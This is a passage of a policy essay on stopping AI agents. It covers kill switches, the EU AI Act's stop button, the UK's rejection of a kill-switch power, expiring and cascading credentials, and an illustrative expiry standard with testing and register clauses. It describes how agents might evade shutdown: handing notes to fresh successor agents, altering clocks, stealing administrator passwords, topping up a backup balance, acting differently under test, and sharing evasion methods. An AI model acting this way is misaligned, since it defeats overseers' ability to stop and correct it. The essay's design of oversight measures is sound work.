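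Companies may also be reluctant to use a working kill switch. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but says that companies' incentives discourage its use, since a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests chips that stop unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Those incentives would then matter less, because the authorities could stop the chips by withholding the message. However, an outage of just over a minute could also stop every chip that relied on the message.

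### A stop button in Europe and a refusal in Britain

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let people interrupt those systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, a useful condition that the American bill lacks. But Article 14 still relies on a person to intervene.

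Most AI agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but many are not high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain uses in areas such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of some products. The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify a further gap between the duties of developers and those of the organisations that use their systems. Developers must build in oversight measures or specify them in the instructions, but it is unclear whether users must put the specified measures in place. Users do have to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. A company could therefore have an agent with a working stop button but no procedure for deciding when to use it. The voluntary code for developers of general-purpose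 models lists loss of control as a risk but does not discuss emergency stops for agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that kill switches suit agents, because somebody has to specify in advance which events should trigger a shutdown, and agents often work in situations nobody foresaw. This objection is good against an automatic trigger but weaker against a button, which a person can press for an unforeseen reason. An expiry largely avoids the problem because its only trigger is the time.

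Their doubt about rollbacks is harder to answer. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent may have already done something irreversible, such as disclosing a secret. An expiry does not help with this either, since it only prevents later actions.

In Britain, campaigners and MPs proposed a broader power. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a page by the campaign group ControlAI, describes an amendment the group worked on with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The amendment would let the government order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reported that the proposals covered AI systems as well as data centres. Members of the House of Lords also called for a kill switch, which they considered a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

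The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a broader reason for not passing an AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his concern that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

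The Cabinet Office has a point, because shutting British data centres would not stop an agent on a server abroad and would cut off everyone else who used them. But a power that stops only some agents may still be worth having in an emergency. The objection is also much weaker against expiring credentials, because British banks and public services could refuse any agent without a current permission, wherever it was running.

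In October the government proposed other powers through the same cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new clause would also give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspectors could use this power to check whether a company's agents shut down on time, but only if the company had set a shutdown time.

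### Permissions that lapse or fall together

Expiry is more common in technical advice than in law. For example, the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government recommends a limited lifespan for agents, but this is not binding. Many online services issue credentials as JSON Web Tokens. The 2015 standard for these tokens defines a field for an expiry time but makes it optional.

Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website, are a better precedent. Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut certificates' maximum lifetime to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029. A browser can warn users about an expired certificate without contacting the website's owner. The rule works because a few browsers check certificates for nearly everyone, whereas AI agents use many services with different rules. Website owners also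 tend to automate renewals, so a current certificate is no evidence that a person is paying attention.

An overseer may also want to cancel a permission early, which is difficult if the agent has passed parts of it to others. Suppose an agent starts 10 sub-agents and each of those starts 10 more, for a total of 111 agents with their own credentials. If the overseer has to cancel each credential separately and has a 1% chance of missing any one of them, the chance of missing at least one is

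1 − 0.99^111 ≈ 67%

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose deriving each sub-agent's credential from its parent's, so that cancelling one credential also cancels all those derived from it. A register would link every agent to a responsible person or organisation. Cancellation would not require the agents' cooperation, because the services they used would refuse their requests.

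An offline service would not learn that a credential had been cancelled, so the proposal also relies on expiry. The service could keep accepting the cancelled credential only until it expired. Likewise, an agent on a device that is out of contact would lose its authority when it reached the limits set in advance.

The proposal covers only services that check these credentials. Those services would refuse a copy that an agent made without permission, because the copy would have no valid credential of its own, but it could still use other services. Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how well their design works.

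A technical shutdown does not settle whether a company is bound by its agent's purchases. If a company presents an agent as authorised to buy goods and then withdraws that authority, it may still have to honour a purchase from a seller who did not know about the withdrawal. A public register could warn sellers, but new legislation might be needed before an entry counted as notice to everyone. An expiry date inside the agent's credential would help because any seller who checked it would know in advance when the agent's authority ended.

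Courts may put pressure on companies before legislatures do. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case covers the Hugging Face attack. In negligence cases, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. An expiry on test agents costs little, so after an accident a company might struggle to justify having left it out.

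### An illustrative standard

The following standard is an illustration with invented numbers. It is modelled on Amended Protocol II, which allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and up to 1 in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

1. **Expiry.** Every agent expires within seven days of its launch or its last renewal by a person. One hour after expiry, no more than 1 agent in 100 may still be able to act.
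2. **Backup.** A different organisation runs a second mechanism that stops agents whose expiry has failed. After 24 hours, no more than 1 agent in 10,000 may still be able to act.
3. **Testing.** An independent tester measures both rates under the conditions of real use, including unfinished tasks and broken connections.
4. **Register.** Whoever deploys an agent registers it before launch, with its expiry date, its location and a responsible person. They also publish how many agents outlived each limit.

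An agent counts as able to act if its sub-agents, scripts or credentials still work, even if its main program has stopped.

### Whether the expiry and backup clauses would work

An independent tester could measure compliance with the expiry clause from the records of the services an agent uses. About 300 trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is within the limit of 1 in 100.

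But an agent could evade the clause without breaking its own timer, by giving its notes to a new agent whose timer has a full seven days left. The expiry date should therefore be attached to the task, so that sub-agents and successors inherit it unless a person renews it. This rule would be hard to enforce if an agent hid its notes where a seemingly unrelated agent would find them.

A percentage limit also assumes that one failure does not cause others. If an army lays 20,000 mines and 1 in 10,000 outlasts both mechanisms, it can expect two live ones, and neither will show the rest how to stay active. Suppose instead that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way around both limits. The chance that at least one succeeds is

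1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If that agent can post its method on a shared message board, like the one in OpenAI's test, thousands of others could copy it. A fleet that met the standard could then fail it almost completely a day later. A better standard would treat deliberate evasion separately from random faults. After even one confirmed case of evasion, it would require every agent that could use the same method to be suspended until the developer has fixed the weakness.

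The backup clause is more expensive to test. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts seven days and costs $1 an hour, the total is about $5 million. A large developer could afford this, but a small one probably could not.

Testers could save money by deliberately switching off the first mechanism, the timer. If the backup fails in 1 in 100 of the cases where the timer has failed, about 300 trials would be enough, at a cost of around $50,000. But switching the timer off cleanly does not show whether one fault can disable both mechanisms, so testers should also disable it in the ways an agent might, such as changing the machine's clock or stealing an administrator's password.

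Having a different organisation run the backup removes some shared weaknesses, but an adaptive agent could still look for others. If the backup is a prepaid balance, for example, an agent that earns money may be able to top it up. The clause should specify that neither the agent nor its operator can extend the backup's limit alone.

### Whether the testing and register clauses would work

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, so testing should include agents in real use. Each week, a tester could choose 1 in 1,000 deployed agents at random and refuse to renew them. These agents could not distinguish the test from a real expiry, because they would actually expire.

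This is like counting duds in Lebanon instead of on a Norwegian test range, except that the tester would know exactly how many agents were due to stop. A fleet of 20,000 would produce 20 results a week, or 1,040 a year. That is enough to check the limit of 1 in 100, but 30,000 results would take nearly 29 years. The tester would still need separate trials for the backup. Customers would also have to accept occasional interruptions, and any agent running an essential service would need a working fallback.

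The register is meant to catch agents that nobody remembers, but it can list only those that somebody registered. A regulator could estimate how many are missing by comparing it with an independent sample. Suppose the register lists 9,000 agents, and the records of several online services show 1,000 different agents, of which 900 are registered. If registered and unregistered agents are equally likely to appear in those records, then

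Total agents ≈ 9,000 × 1,000 / 900 = 10,000

About 1,000 agents would be missing from the register. This estimate would be too low if any agents avoided those services or copied a registered agent's identity, so the method is much better at finding careless owners than hostile agents.

Owners would have a stronger reason to register their agents if other organisations refused to deal with unregistered ones. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that lodges a claim with a government department after the company that deployed it has dissolved. Under their proposal, the department would reject the claim unless the agent had a valid credential tied to an identifiable person or organisation. Criminals could still register false owners, but they would have to deceive the registry as well as the department.

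### Whether to ban unstoppable agents

This standard could not apply to an agent deliberately designed so that nobody could stop it. Governments could ban such agents and use the standard for the rest. The ban and the standard would then complement each other, unlike the two mine treaties, which set different rules for the same weapons.

The case for banning unstoppable AI agents is that nobody could correct one if its behaviour changed or if criminals took control of it. One of the main arguments for banning mines, that they harm soldiers and children indiscriminately, does not apply to these agents, because one could spend years doing something harmless, such as publishing weather forecasts.

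The argument about usefulness favours a ban on unstoppable agents more than a ban on mines, because armies can give military reasons for using mines, while most people who deploy an agent want to be able to stop it. An exception might be a journalist who wants an agent to keep publishing news after the government tries to shut the agent down. That journalist needs protection only from that government. Trusted people in several countries could share the power to renew the agent, so that no single government could easily stop it.

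A ban would need a definition that applied regardless of the designer's stated intent. It could follow the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lists features that inspectors can check. A law could prohibit anyone from deploying an agent that can renew its own permission and can also buy computing power or copy itself without a person's approval. The ban would apply even if the owner called the agent a harmless experiment, but it would not cover an ordinary agent that gained these abilities after launch, so the standard would still have to limit what agents could do before they expired.

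A ban on agents that nobody can stop would be harder to enforce than a ban on mines. Investigators can photograph a mine in a field, but an agent's code may be on a private server, and an agent in one country can cause harm in any other. A ban would also not directly affect an agent already running, so governments would have to punish the people who released it and require cloud providers, banks and other services to refuse to serve it. Dean Ball objects that a ban would push such agents into crime, which is a reasonable concern for agents that could otherwise earn money legally. But an agent that nobody can stop could turn to crime later anyway, and by then it might have the money to run many more copies.
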